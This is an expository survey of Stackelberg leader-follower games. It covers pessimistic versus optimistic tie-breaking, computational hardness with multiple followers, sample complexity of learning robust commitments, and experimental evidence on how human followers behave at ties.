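Committing to a mixed strategy never lowers the leader's worst equilibrium payoff in a two-player game, but von Stengel and Zamir show that it can when the leader faces a team of two. In their example, the leader's worst equilibrium payoff under commitment is −5/2, lower than every Nash payoff of the simultaneous game, one of which is −5/4.

The following game has the same two values. The table gives the leader's payoff, and each follower gains what the leader loses.

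| | Both followers choose left | Both choose right | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader plays B | 0 | −5 | 0 |

If all three choose at once, in one equilibrium each of them tosses a fair coin. Both followers then pick the correct side a quarter of the time, and the leader gets −5/4 on average. In the other equilibria, both followers pick the wrong side and the leader loses nothing. For example, if the leader plays T and both followers choose right, neither follower can gain by switching alone.

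Suppose the leader commits to a fair coin. The followers can both choose left and expect 5/2 each. At any other commitment, they can both choose the side the leader's coin favours and expect more, so L is −5/2.

The leader's commitment helps the followers because they no longer have to be unpredictable. In the simultaneous game, followers who were sure to choose left would lose everything to a leader who played B. They can avoid this by randomising, but because they do so separately, they fail to match half the time. Once the leader has committed, the followers can safely agree on one side. A single player who controlled both followers would get 5/2 even in the simultaneous game, by tossing one coin for both.

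### Finding the worst equilibrium

Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, in *Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, study finite games in which the leader can randomise but each follower plays a single action. This restriction makes the optimistic problem easy, because the leader can solve one linear programme for each combination of follower actions to find the best commitment that makes that combination an equilibrium.

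The pessimistic problem remains hard:

| Number of followers | Single actions, optimistic | Single actions, pessimistic | Randomising followers, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| 3 or more | Polynomial time | NP-hard, even to approximate | NP-hard, even to approximate |

With three followers and payoffs between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within d of L, for any fixed d < 1, unless P = NP. Since L also lies between 0 and 1, this rules out almost any useful guarantee. "Polynomial" here refers to the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of followers, so even a polynomial-time algorithm could take exponentially longer as followers are added.

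The proof for two followers uses the *independent set* problem, which asks for a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. The leader has one action for each point. The payoffs ensure that the followers can agree on a point in equilibrium exactly when the leader plays it with probability at least c, where c is small. If the followers agree on point i, the leader gets 1 for playing a different point not linked to i, gets 0 for playing i, and takes a large loss for playing a point linked to i.

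The leader therefore wants to spread its probability evenly over as many unlinked points as possible. With J such points, it secures (J − 1)/J. If there are three points and only 2 and 3 are linked, the leader plays points 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each and secures 1/2. Adding point 3 would create another equilibrium and give the leader a very low payoff in the equilibrium at point 2. As with near-best replies, the leader must consider a set of possible outcomes at once, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially.

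### An algorithm for the supremum

The best worst-case commitment may again not exist. Suppose the leader chooses a probability ρ and the followers always have an equilibrium that gives the leader 5 + 5ρ. Once ρ reaches 1/2, a second equilibrium appears that gives the leader 1. The optimistic value is 10, at ρ = 1. The worst-case value is 7.5, which the leader can approach by raising ρ toward 1/2 but cannot reach.

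The algorithm in *Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers* handles this as follows:

1. It divides the combinations of follower actions into those that are to be equilibria and those that are not. Each such division is an *outcome configuration*.
2. For each configuration that some commitment produces, it finds the commitment that maximises the leader's lowest payoff over the listed equilibria. This search includes the boundary, where an excluded combination may become an equilibrium.
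3. The highest value over all configurations is L.
4. If no commitment reaches L, the algorithm returns one whose worst-case score is within α of it, for any positive α that the leader chooses.

In the example, the configuration with one equilibrium gives 7.5 at the boundary, and the configuration with two equilibria gives 1. With α = 0.01, the leader can play ρ = 0.498 and secure 7.49.

Two followers with four actions each have 16 combinations of actions and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible configurations. With ten actions each, they have 2¹⁰⁰ configurations. Coniglio and colleagues also embed the search in a *branch-and-bound* scheme, which discards groups of configurations that cannot contain the best plan, and found it much faster in practice.

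The restriction to single actions also affects what the leader's guarantee means, because some commitments leave the followers with no equilibrium in single actions, and the method scores these commitments as minus infinity. Coniglio and colleagues argue that single-action equilibria exist in many applications, including models of congestion and road tolls.

An equilibrium in which the followers randomise can also be worse for the leader than any equilibrium in single actions. Suppose two followers each choose one of two actions, and they and the leader all get 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. The leader gets 1 in either matching equilibrium, but expects only 1/2 in the equilibrium where each follower tosses a fair coin. Letting a single follower randomise never lowers the leader's worst-case score.

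### Why pessimism adds a third level

In many optimisation models, followers choose from a continuous range and can limit one another's options. Aussel and colleagues asked whether such problems are really harder than ordinary bilevel programmes with one follower. They found that under the optimistic rule, every problem with several followers is equivalent to a problem with one:

1. The leader makes its own decision and proposes a choice for every follower.
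2. An imaginary follower then makes all the followers' choices. It minimises the sum of their costs, calculating each follower's cost as if the others kept to the proposal.
3. The leader must make a proposal that the imaginary follower returns unchanged.

Each term in the sum depends on only one follower's new choice, so minimising the sum gives each follower a best reply to the proposal. The equilibria are exactly the proposals that this minimisation returns unchanged. In the matching game of Li and colleagues, it turns the proposal (0, 1) into (1, 0) but leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The optimistic rule lets the leader choose any equilibrium.

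A pessimistic leader can't choose the equilibrium, so an adversary chooses it. This adds a level between the leader and the imaginary follower. Aussel and colleagues prove that the resulting three-level problem is equivalent to the original if the worst outcome is attained in a suitable sense. This condition always holds when the data are linear.

They also prove the converse, that a pessimistic problem with two followers can represent any optimistic three-level problem. One follower has a constant cost, so every option open to the middle-level player appears among the equilibria. The other follower solves the bottom-level problem. The leader proposes a choice for the middle-level player, and the constraints require that no equilibrium be better for that player than the proposed one. Because this requirement covers every equilibrium, it replaces the middle-level player's optimisation.

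For linear problems with several followers, deciding whether the leader can keep its cost below a given number remains NP-complete under the optimistic rule. Under the pessimistic rule, the same problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with only two followers. So unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, no polynomial-time method can turn every pessimistic linear problem with several followers into an optimistic linear bilevel programme.

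The shape of the followers' reply set helps to explain the difference. One follower's best replies to a linear problem form a single polyhedron, and a linear programme can find the reply that is worst for the leader. The equilibria of several followers form a union of polyhedra, possibly very many, so even checking a proposed plan can be hard. But in the finite games of Coniglio and colleagues, the payoff table lists every outcome, so the leader can check a plan by going through the table.

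In the proof, two followers with continuous choices imitate one who must choose whole units. One follower chooses a fraction y between 0 and 1. The other makes u as large as possible without exceeding y or 1 − y, and the first follower's constraints require u to be at most 0. An equilibrium therefore exists only if y is 0 or 1. Aussel and colleagues use this device to encode the knapsack problem in which the leader removes items and the follower packs the rest. In their version, the follower who packs has a constant cost and so is indifferent among all possible packings. The hard cases therefore involve many ties, and the proof doesn't settle whether problems with strict preferences are as hard. In the independent-set proof, by contrast, the equilibria are strict whenever the leader plays the points in question with probability above c.

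Replacing a constraint with a large enough penalty for violating it, which often works with one follower, can also fail with several. In an example that Aussel and colleagues obtained from OpenAI's GPT, the leader minimises an objective that must rise from 0 to 1 to satisfy a constraint in every equilibrium. If the objective stays at 0, the leader can make the worst violation as small as it likes but never zero. The penalised objective can therefore get close to 0 at any penalty rate, so the penalised problem gives the wrong answer.

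### Near-equilibria in continuous time

In Li and colleagues' main model, several players influence the direction of a random state that evolves continuously. They score the leader's plan using *ε-equilibria*, outcomes in which no follower can gain more than ε by changing its own behaviour, because a small change in the plan can completely alter the set of exact equilibria, and there may be none. For each ε they take the leader's best worst-case value, then let ε shrink to zero.

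With one follower, continuous payoffs and a fixed compact set of replies, this kind of limit equals L. With unbounded choices it can be lower. In one of their examples, each of two followers chooses a non-negative effort a₁ or a₂, and both get

a₁a₂ / [(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)].

The only exact equilibrium is for both followers to choose 0. If either made a positive effort, the other could always gain by trying a little harder, so would have no best reply. But if both make very large efforts, each gets almost 1 and has almost nothing more to gain, so these choices are near-equilibria. The leader gets up to 4 when both efforts are 0, but can guarantee only 1 against the near-equilibria. A leader who plans for the exact equilibrium is relying on the followers to accept nothing when each could get almost 1.

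Their Theorem 2.4 removes the requirement that the followers be near equilibrium. An adversary may choose any behaviour for them but must compensate the leader in proportion to how far that behaviour is from equilibrium. As the rate of compensation grows, the leader's value rises to the limit defined above. The theorem assumes that the payoffs and dynamics are bounded and uniformly continuous, and that ε-equilibria exist for every plan and every ε.

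This turns the problem into a zero-sum game between the leader and the adversary. Li and colleagues derive an equation for the value of such games, but they describe the derivation as heuristic. The equation requires strong technical conditions that their original problem violates, so there is still no rigorous way to solve that problem.

### Very large populations

*Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2022) considers infinitely many identical followers. In such a *mean-field game*, each follower responds to the distribution of the whole population, which no individual can affect. The leader acts once at the start, and the followers then play for a fixed number of periods. The leader's score is its payoff in the ε-equilibrium that is worst for it, where ε is a fixed measure of how imperfectly the followers optimise.

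Their Theorem 3.3 shows that finding this worst outcome is equivalent to solving one constrained optimisation problem. A leader with a finite list of actions can solve one such problem for each action and compare the results. The method doesn't require the followers to have only one equilibrium, which earlier work on mean-field games often assumed.

The leader's score can jump when ε changes slightly. In one example, the leader is a predator and the followers are prey. Each prey animal scores 1 in a shelter. In the open, it scores the share of the population in the open, minus 0.1. The predator hunts in the open and scores 1 minus that share.

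A lone animal in the open loses 1.1 compared with staying in the shelter, but if all the prey gather in the open, each loses only 0.1. With ε just below 0.1, the worst ε-equilibrium has about a tenth of the prey in the open, and the predator gets about 0.9. At ε = 0.1, the whole population may gather in the open, which leaves the predator with 0 even though each animal's mistake is small.

Errors in the leader's model can have the same effect. Suppose that ε is exactly 0.1 and the predator's model slightly understates what the prey get in the open. According to the model, hunting at full effort secures about 0.9 and a lazier approach about 0.6. In reality they secure 0 and 0.3. The predator therefore hunts at full effort and secures 0.3 less than it would with the lazier approach, however small the model's error is.

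The leader can correct for this by planning with a larger tolerance than the followers really have. In the example, with a slightly larger ε, the predator's calculation again includes the crowd in the open, and the predator chooses the lazier approach. Guo, Hu and Zhang prove that this works in general if payoffs and dynamics respond smoothly to the population. As the error shrinks, so does the extra tolerance, and the leader's plan becomes nearly optimal for the true game.

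If only the payoffs contain errors, an extra tolerance of twice the error times the number of periods is enough, similar to the doubling rule for one follower. Errors in how followers move between states require much more tolerance, because the bound multiplies them by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of periods. With two states, eleven periods and a moderate response to the population (a Lipschitz constant of 1), the factor is about 12.6 million. An error of one in a million in each transition probability then requires an extra tolerance of about 25. If each period's payoff lies between −1 and 1, that is more than a follower could gain or lose in the whole game, so every outcome would count as an equilibrium. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for short games or very accurate models.

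## Can a leader learn a worst-case plan without knowing the follower's payoffs?

A leader can work out the best-reply set exactly only if it knows the follower's payoffs, because no finite sample can distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference. A set estimated from data may leave out a reply that would ruin the leader, or include one that the follower would never choose. If the leader can strengthen the follower's preference for the reply it wants, the loss from these errors shrinks as data accumulate. Otherwise, a large loss may remain however much data the leader collects.

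### How sampling error changes the plan

Suppose the leader chooses a or b, and the follower sees the choice and answers left or right. The average rewards are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0.51 | 0, 0.49 |
| b | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

Playing b gives the leader 0.5 whatever the follower does. Playing a gives 1 if the follower prefers left and 0 if it prefers right. The follower prefers left by 0.02, so a is the better choice.

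Suppose the leader doesn't know the follower's average rewards, and each observed reward is either 0 or 1. After 100 observations of each reply to a, the leader will mistakenly rank right above left about 39 per cent of the time. It will then play b and get 0.5 instead of 1. If the true averages were swapped, the opposite mistake would lead it to play a and get 0 instead of 0.5.

More data solve the problem in this game, but not in a game where the follower's preference is weaker. The table shows the approximate chance of ranking the replies wrongly, with ties between the averages broken by a coin flip.

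| Follower's true preference | 100 observations per reply | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 39% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 0.002 | 49% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 0.0002 | 50% | 49% | 39% |

### A loss that no sample size rules out

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021) formalized this difficulty as a theorem in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*. In their model, a learner can try any pair of actions and observe a noisy reward between 0 and 1 for each player. In their main setting, the leader commits to a single action, which is scored by the leader's reward against the follower's worst best reply.

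Their Theorem 1 shows that for every learning method and every sample size, there is a game with two actions per player in which, with probability at least 1/3, the method picks an action whose worst-case score is at least 1/2 below the best achievable worst-case score.

The proof uses the game above and its mirror image, in which the follower slightly prefers right. For N samples, Bai and colleagues set the follower's preference to 1/√(13.5N), which is about 0.0027 for 10,000 samples. The two games then produce such similar data that no method can reliably tell them apart, and the leader's correct action in one game loses 1/2 in the other.

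The hard game in the theorem depends on the sample size, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular game is impossible to learn. In any fixed finite game, the leader can treat replies as tied when their estimated rewards differ by less than a threshold, and reduce the threshold more slowly than the sampling error shrinks. The estimated best-reply sets will eventually be correct. But the leader can't tell when this has happened, because the number of samples it needs depends on the reward differences it is trying to estimate.

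Randomising helps only partly. If the leader could commit to playing a and b with probability 1/2 each, it would lose 1/4 in either game, and no other mixture does better in both.

### Planning against estimated near-best replies

Bai and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. For a chosen accuracy ε, their algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner samples every pair of actions equally often, until all the average rewards are very likely to be within ε/8 of their true values.
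2. For each leader action, it lists the follower replies whose estimated reward is within 3ε/4 of the highest.
3. It scores each leader action by the lowest estimated leader reward on that action's list, and picks the action with the highest score.

A comparison of two estimated rewards can be wrong by up to ε/4. Each list therefore contains every reply whose true reward is within ε/2 of the best, including every true best reply. It contains no reply whose true reward is more than ε below the best.

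The chosen action's worst-case score is at least V − ε, where V is the most the leader could secure if the follower might choose any reply within ε of its best. Bai and colleagues call the difference between L and V the *gap* of the game. The worst-case score is therefore below L by at most the gap plus ε.

With ε = 0.1, the algorithm lists both replies to a, so it plays b and gets 0.5. The gap is 0.5 in the original game and 0 in its mirror image. The leader gives up the chance of getting 1 to avoid the risk of getting 0. It would need an ε below 0.02 to justify playing a.

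With m leader actions and n follower replies, the algorithm needs about mn/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. For the two-action game, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence at ε = 0.1 after about 18,500 observations of each action–reply pair, and at ε = 0.01 after about 1.85 million. Bai and colleagues show that no method can do much better in general. With fewer than a constant times mn/ε² samples, any method will, in some game, lose at least the gap plus ε with probability at least 1/3.

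The gap is zero if, for every leader action, the follower's best reply beats every other reply by more than ε. It is also zero in zero-sum games, and at most ε when the two players have the same payoffs.

An optimistic leader has the same problem. In the mirror-image game, the follower prefers right by a tiny amount, but an optimistic learner may count left as a best reply to a. It then plays a, expects 1 and gets 0. Bai and colleagues give an optimistic version of their algorithm that needs as many samples as the original, but its guarantee depends on a different gap, the largest amount by which near-best replies can make a promising leader action look better than it is.

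The approach extends to larger problems. For example, a government might set a tax rate, and a citizen might then plan work over H periods, moving among S possible states. In this case, the learner needs roughly H⁵S²mn/ε² rounds of play when ε is small. If rewards are linear in d known features of the actions, the learner needs only about d²/ε² samples, regardless of the number of actions.

### How a small tolerance reduces the loss

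A leader who can randomise may be able to strengthen the follower's preference by mixing in another action. Gan and colleagues use the same sampling model to learn a robust Stackelberg equilibrium. They estimate every payoff to within ε, raise the tolerance from δ to δ + 2ε, and play the robust commitment of the estimated game.

By the doubling rule for errors in a model, the extra 2ε covers every reply that is near-best in the true game. In turn, every reply that counts as near-best in the estimated game is near-best in the true game at δ + 4ε. The leader's robust score is thus at least

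R(δ + 4ε) − 2ε,

where the final 2ε allows for errors in the leader's own payoffs. The method needs about mn/ε² samples, apart from a logarithmic factor.

If δ + 4ε is below the inducibility gap Δ, the continuity of R limits the leader's loss to 4ε/(Δ − δ) + 2ε, a bound proportional to ε. If δ is at least Δ, the robust value may drop when the tolerance rises slightly above δ. In the earlier game where both players choose a number from 1 to 5, a leader with a tolerance of 0.01 who adds even a tiny allowance for sampling error will plan for 0.8 instead of 1.

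Gan and colleagues prove that both kinds of loss are unavoidable in general. In their example for δ below Δ, one action gives the leader a payoff of 1 if the follower makes the desired reply. The follower prefers that reply by either slightly more or slightly less than δ. Another action strengthens this preference but gives the leader nothing.

Take δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5. If the follower's preference is 0.11, the leader doesn't need the strengthening action. If it is 0.09, the leader must play that action about 2.4 per cent of the time. A leader who can't tell which is true can play it that often as a precaution and lose only a little. With N samples, a leader can't reliably detect differences much smaller than 1/√N, so no method can guarantee a loss of smaller order than 1/√N.

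When δ is at least Δ, the example gives the leader no such protection. Its only alternative is a safe action worth 1/2, and its loss stays at about 1/2 no matter how many samples it has.

### Learning the optimistic solution

A leader who wants the optimistic value H can also benefit from planning with a small tolerance. Suppose an inspector knows its own payoffs and has estimated each of the inspectee's payoffs with an error below 0.1. The inspectee is actually indifferent between complying and cheating at an inspection rate of 0.10, but the estimated tie could be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.12. The inspector can either inspect at the estimated tie or choose the rate at which complying beats cheating by 0.2 under the estimated payoffs.

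| Plan | Possible inspection rates | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated tie | 0.08 to 0.12 | About −9.6 or worse if the rate is below 0.10; otherwise −0.12 or better |
| Estimated margin of 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.14 | −0.14 or better |

The estimated tie remains unsafe even with more data. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the estimate falls below the true tie about half the time, and the inspectee then cheats. With the margin, the inspector loses less than 0.04 compared with H, and this loss shrinks as the estimates improve.

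Gan and colleagues show that if Δ is positive, a leader can come within ε of H using about 1/ε² samples and polynomial computing time. The leader doesn't have to solve the hard robust problem exactly, because it can use the usual mixture to move away from the tie in the estimated game.

The rate "about 1/ε²" applies for a fixed Δ. For small errors, the bound on the loss is roughly inversely proportional to Δ, so if Δ is halved, the leader needs about four times as many samples for the same guarantee.

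Gan and colleagues describe this result as a strict improvement on the earlier algorithm in both guarantee and running time, which is fair for mixed commitments in games where Δ is positive. Bai and colleagues had left open whether the mixed version of their worst-case algorithm could run in polynomial time, and the exact-cover proof shows that the algorithm's main step is NP-hard. The new result doesn't contradict their Theorem 1, because Δ is zero in both of the games used to prove it.

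### Learning over many stages

Zhong and colleagues prove that a leader can learn under the pessimistic rule in multi-stage games with myopic followers. For this rule, but not for the optimistic one, they need to assume that only the leader's action affects the next state. Their main results under both rules also assume that all the players' rewards are known and that the leader can solve the one-stage game at each state.

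When the rewards are known, the leader can calculate the followers' best replies exactly, so sampling error no longer causes a problem at ties. The leader has to learn only how its own actions move the game between states. Zhong and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate unknown rewards before planning, but errors in those estimates can put the wrong replies in the best-reply sets, as in the two-action example.

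In the online version, the leader learns by playing K episodes of H stages each. Its *regret* is its total shortfall from the equilibrium policy. With d features describing the transitions, the regret is at most of order H²√(d³K), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. If the followers' actions do slightly affect the next state, the bound gains a term proportional to that effect and to the total number of stages, so the average shortfall may not shrink to zero.

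In the offline version, the leader has a fixed dataset and can't experiment. Its loss is small if the data cover the states and leader actions that arise under the equilibrium policy. The data don't have to cover the followers' actions, because those actions don't influence the transitions.

Offline learning uses a different kind of pessimism, which is easy to confuse with pessimism about ties. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of choices that the data cover poorly. The online algorithm adds a bonus to such choices instead, to encourage exploration. Either adjustment can accompany either tie-breaking rule. Suppose two tied replies appear to be worth 8 and 2 to the leader, and the adjustment for limited data is 1:

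| | Optimistic rule | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Online, with a bonus | 9 | 3 |
| Offline, with a penalty | 7 | 1 |

With enough relevant data, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimates approach 8 and 2, so the difference of 6 between the tie-breaking rules remains.

### Learning from what followers do

Many leaders can observe the follower's choices but not its rewards. If an inspectee always plays a best reply, the inspector can find the tie by repeatedly halving the range of possible inspection rates. It tries 0.5 first, then 0.25 if the inspectee complies. Ten trials narrow the range to less than 0.001.

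This becomes much harder when the leader faces followers with different payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) considers a follower whose type can change from round to round. If the leader sees only the follower's actions, then in some games every learning method's regret grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, it can bring its average regret toward zero without knowing any of those payoffs in advance.

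These results assume exact best replies. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) makes the same assumption and describes its model of short-sighted followers as consistent with the literature. Without this assumption, the inspector's search could end at any inspection rate between 0.05 and 0.15, because an inspectee who may overlook losses below 0.5 could either comply or cheat at those rates. An inspector who knows how strongly the inspection rate affects the inspectee's payoff could allow for this by adding 0.10 to the rate the search finds. Gan and colleagues leave the general problem of learning a robust plan without seeing the follower's payoffs to future work.

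Some followers make mistakes because they are still learning. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, Yu and Chen (2024) let both players learn from noisy rewards and assume that each leader action has a unique best reply. A follower using a standard learning method needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/g² to find the best reply, where g is the smallest margin between a best and a second-best reply. If g is ten times smaller, finding the best reply takes about 100 times as many rounds.

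While the follower is still learning its best replies, the leader may see poor results from a good action and abandon it. Yu and Chen show that the leader's regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They address this by having the leader explore more, which gives the follower time to learn.

Even a follower who learns successfully may not break ties in the leader's favour. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that if the leader repeats one strategy, a follower whose average regret vanishes will converge to a best reply. The paper also assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. But a follower has no regret about playing either of two tied best replies, so learning alone doesn't justify this assumption.

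A follower who knows the leader's payoffs can also mislead a leader who is learning. Yu and Chen give this example:

| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Second action | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

If the follower always played its best reply, the leader would choose the first action and get 0.3, while the follower would get 0.1. But the follower can answer the first action with its second reply, which lowers its own payoff by only 0.05. The leader then learns that the first action gives it 0.1 and the second gives it 0.2, so it switches to the second action and the follower gets 1. Planning for near-best replies doesn't prevent this, because a leader choosing between the two actions with a tolerance slightly above 0.05 would pick the second one from the start.

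## What do followers do at ties, and which assumption fits them?

An indifferent follower has no selfish reason to prefer one reply to another, so the leader can't tell from the follower's payoffs whether to expect help or harm. Experiments with people suggest that neither always helping the leader nor always harming the leader describes followers well, and that their choice at a tie can depend on what the leader has just done.

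### Ties that followers can see

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) ran 29 small games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In seven of these games, the person who chose last received the same amount of money either way, but one option was much better for someone else. In six of the seven, a first mover could either take a fixed outcome or leave the choice to this last person, the responder. Everyone knew all the payoffs. Responders decided without knowing what the first mover had done, and their decision counted only if the first mover had left the choice to them.

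The last column of the table averages the first mover's payoff over the choices that responders made.

| What the first mover gave up by passing on the choice | First mover's payoff: better / worse option | Share of responders choosing the worse option | First mover's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no earlier move) | 750 / 400 | 31% of 26 | 642 |
| 750 for itself, 0 for the responder | 750 / 400 | 6% of 36 | 731 |
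| 550 for each player | 750 / 400 | 33% of 36 | 633 |
| 100 for itself, 1,000 for the responder | 125 / 75 | 34% of 32 | 108 |
| 450 for itself, 900 for the responder | 400 / 200 | 35% of 26 | 331 |
| 800 for each of three players | 1,200 / 100 | 80% of 15 | 320 |
| 800 for each of three players | 1,200 / 200 | 86% of 21 | 343 |

In the five two-person games, 42 of 156 responders (27 per cent) chose the option that was worse for the other player. They did so least often after a generous move, when the first mover had given up a sure 750 so that the responder would get 400 instead of nothing. After an unkind move, only about a third punished the first mover, although doing so would not have lowered their own payoff. This was roughly the same share as when there had been no earlier move.

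In the three-person games, by contrast, most responders chose against the first mover. By passing on the choice, the first mover gave up an equal split for a chance at 1,200, at the expense of the other two players. The responder then decided whether the first mover or the third player would get the 1,200, and 30 of 36 responders gave it to the third player.

Neither extreme rule would have served first movers well in every game. In the third row, a pessimist keeps the 550, but letting the second mover choose was worth 633 on average. In the last two rows, an optimist gives up 800 in the hope of 1,200 and gets less than 350 on average. Most first movers seem to have expected this, since only about one in twenty let the second mover choose in those two games.

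A follower may prefer one reply to another even when both pay it the same amount. Charness and Rabin attribute about 70 per cent of choices in such cases to a wish to raise total payoffs and help the worse off, 20 per cent to a dislike of unequal payoffs, and 10 per cent to a wish to come out ahead. A follower with any of these motives has one best reply, and the leader sees a tie only because its model of the follower omits the motive.

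A small cost can make harmful choices less common. Charness and Rabin cite experiments by Charness and Grosskopf (2001) in which people received 600 whether they gave the other person 600 or 900, and about 33 per cent chose 600. Only 12 per cent held the other person to 600 instead of 1,200 when doing so cost them 25 pesetas (less than 20 US cents). But many people will still accept a small cost to be kind. With no earlier move, about half of Charness and Rabin's responders gave up 25 units to raise the other player's payoff from 400 to 750. A leader who judges each commitment by the follower's worst near-best reply ignores such generosity.

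These were small groups, mostly students, playing for modest sums, and the first movers chose single actions rather than randomised commitments.

### Ties that followers have to calculate

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested followers in a setting closer to a security game. Three pirates guarded eight doors at random, and each participant chose one door to rob. The participants saw both sides' payoffs for every door and earned or lost 15 cents per point. 218 people played 2,960 games across four payoff tables and four levels of information about the guards, from no observations to the exact probability that each door was guarded.

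Six methods planned the guarding:

- an optimistic method called DOBSS, which Los Angeles airport was using at the time
- a robust method, which guarded against any reply costing the follower less than 2.5 points
- two versions of the robust method that also allowed for *anchoring*, the tendency to treat all possibilities as equally likely until there is good evidence otherwise
- a maximin plan
- a plan that chose doors uniformly at random

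The optimistic plans left most of the doors tied. In the first payoff table, six doors each gave the follower an expected 1.38 points, but they were worth very different amounts to the leader:

| Door | Chance of a guard | Follower expects | Leader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61% | 1.38 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 45% | 1.38 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 56% | 1.38 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 58% | 1.38 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.38 | −1.38 |
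| 8 | 27% | 1.38 | −4.57 |
| 6 | 0% | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | −5 |

The optimistic rule predicts door 7. Of the 40 people who saw the exact probabilities, five chose it. The other two payoff tables in which the players' interests were not directly opposed each had seven tied doors, and four and ten people out of 40 chose the predicted one. In total, 19 of 120 choices (16 per cent) matched the rule's prediction, about as many as if people had picked among the tied doors at random.

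In the first table, the leader averaged −2.19, even worse than the −1.02 expected if followers had chosen among the six tied doors with equal probability. At least 12 of the 40 followers must have chosen door 1 or door 8 to bring the average that low, and probably more did. Guards were rarely or never at those doors, so the followers may have cared more about not being caught than about their expected points. With only 40 choices, chance could explain part of the difference.

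The participants also had to notice the ties by weighing a reward and a penalty for each of eight doors, so their choices reflect rough calculation as well as indifference. A leader facing human followers usually has to deal with both.

### Did the robust plans do better?

In the first payoff table, when followers knew the exact probabilities, the robust method with a fixed allowance for anchoring earned −0.33 on average. The optimistic plan earned −2.19, which was worse than the roughly −1.6 that maximin guaranteed. Pooling the first two tables, Pita and colleagues found that this version of the robust method did significantly better than every other method whenever followers had some information about the guards.

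The robust method's advantage came partly from its allowance for anchoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of guarding against near-best replies. Without that allowance, the robust method still beat the optimistic one in these two tables when followers had many observations or knew the exact probabilities, but by a smaller margin.

The third table was an exception. With exact probabilities, the optimistic plan earned −1.5, significantly better than any other method. The leader had less to lose from the followers' choices, since an even split among the tied doors would have given it −1.23. The basic robust plan secured only −1.66 against the replies it guarded against, so its caution lost the leader more than it saved. In a later test with 40 new participants, a robust plan with a different allowance for anchoring earned −1.35.

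In the fourth table the game was zero-sum, so the optimistic, maximin and basic robust methods all produced the same plan.

As Gan and colleagues pointed out, the robust method breaks ties in the leader's favour at the edge of its 2.5-point tolerance, so it leaves out harmful replies that earn the follower exactly 2.5 points less than the best reply. In the first table, the robust plan made door 3 the follower's best choice, worth about 3.30 points, and left five other doors worth about 0.80, exactly 2.5 less. The plan was supposed to secure the leader −0.36, but the leader would get −3.69 or −4.58 at two of those five doors. Of the 40 followers who knew the probabilities, 12 chose one of the five, giving up about 37 cents each in expectation. The tolerance was therefore too small to cover nearly a third of these followers.

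If the tolerance is set to zero, every tied reply is at the edge, and the method becomes optimistic again. A leader who wants protection against exact ties therefore needs a small positive tolerance.

### Predicting mistakes instead of bounding them

Under *quantal response*, the approach behind the Boston port patrols, the follower may choose any reply but is more likely to choose better ones. In the usual logit version, the probability of reply y is proportional to

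exp(λ × the follower's expected payoff from y).

The number λ measures the follower's precision. If λ is 0, the follower chooses at random, and as λ grows, its choices approach best replies. Tied replies are always equally likely.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) use this model in *Beyond Best Response* to plan decoys in computer networks. They expected a quantal plan to do well by spreading decoys over more machines. But for attackers of moderate precision, the quantal plan was nearly identical to the optimistic plan, and its advantage came from ties.

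When a very precise quantal follower faces a tie, the optimistic value overstates the leader's payoff by the difference between the tied reply that is best for the leader and the average tied reply. In one network that Rahman and colleagues studied, five targets tied and the optimistic value was about half a point too high. In another, nine targets worth between −63.1 and −91.7 to the defender tied, and the optimistic value was about 17 points too high.

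The quantal plan beat the optimistic plan by 46 to 175 per cent in all 144 scenarios in which the defender misjudged the attacker, and in all 25 settings of the game's parameters. But the attackers were simulated, and the optimistic plan was exactly at a tie. A plan a sensible distance from the tie would have been a harder test.

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues proposed a robust alternative to modelling human decisions in detail. Rahman and colleagues report that MATCH, a robust method by Pita and co-authors, can beat quantal methods when the quantal model's parameters are badly calibrated. This makes sense because a robust plan doesn't use those parameters.

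Quantal response based only on the follower's own payoff doesn't fit the human evidence well. At a visible tie, it predicts that half of responders will choose each option, but in Charness and Rabin's games the share choosing the option that was worse for the leader ranged from 6 to 86 per cent. In the pirates' first table, it predicts an average leader payoff between −1.51 and −1.02 for every λ, well above the −2.19 observed. The follower's payoff in the model has to include other motives. Charness and Rabin fitted a logit model in which people also care about the other player's money, with an estimated weight of about 0.42 for people who were ahead and close to zero for people who were behind.

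### The case for and against each extreme rule

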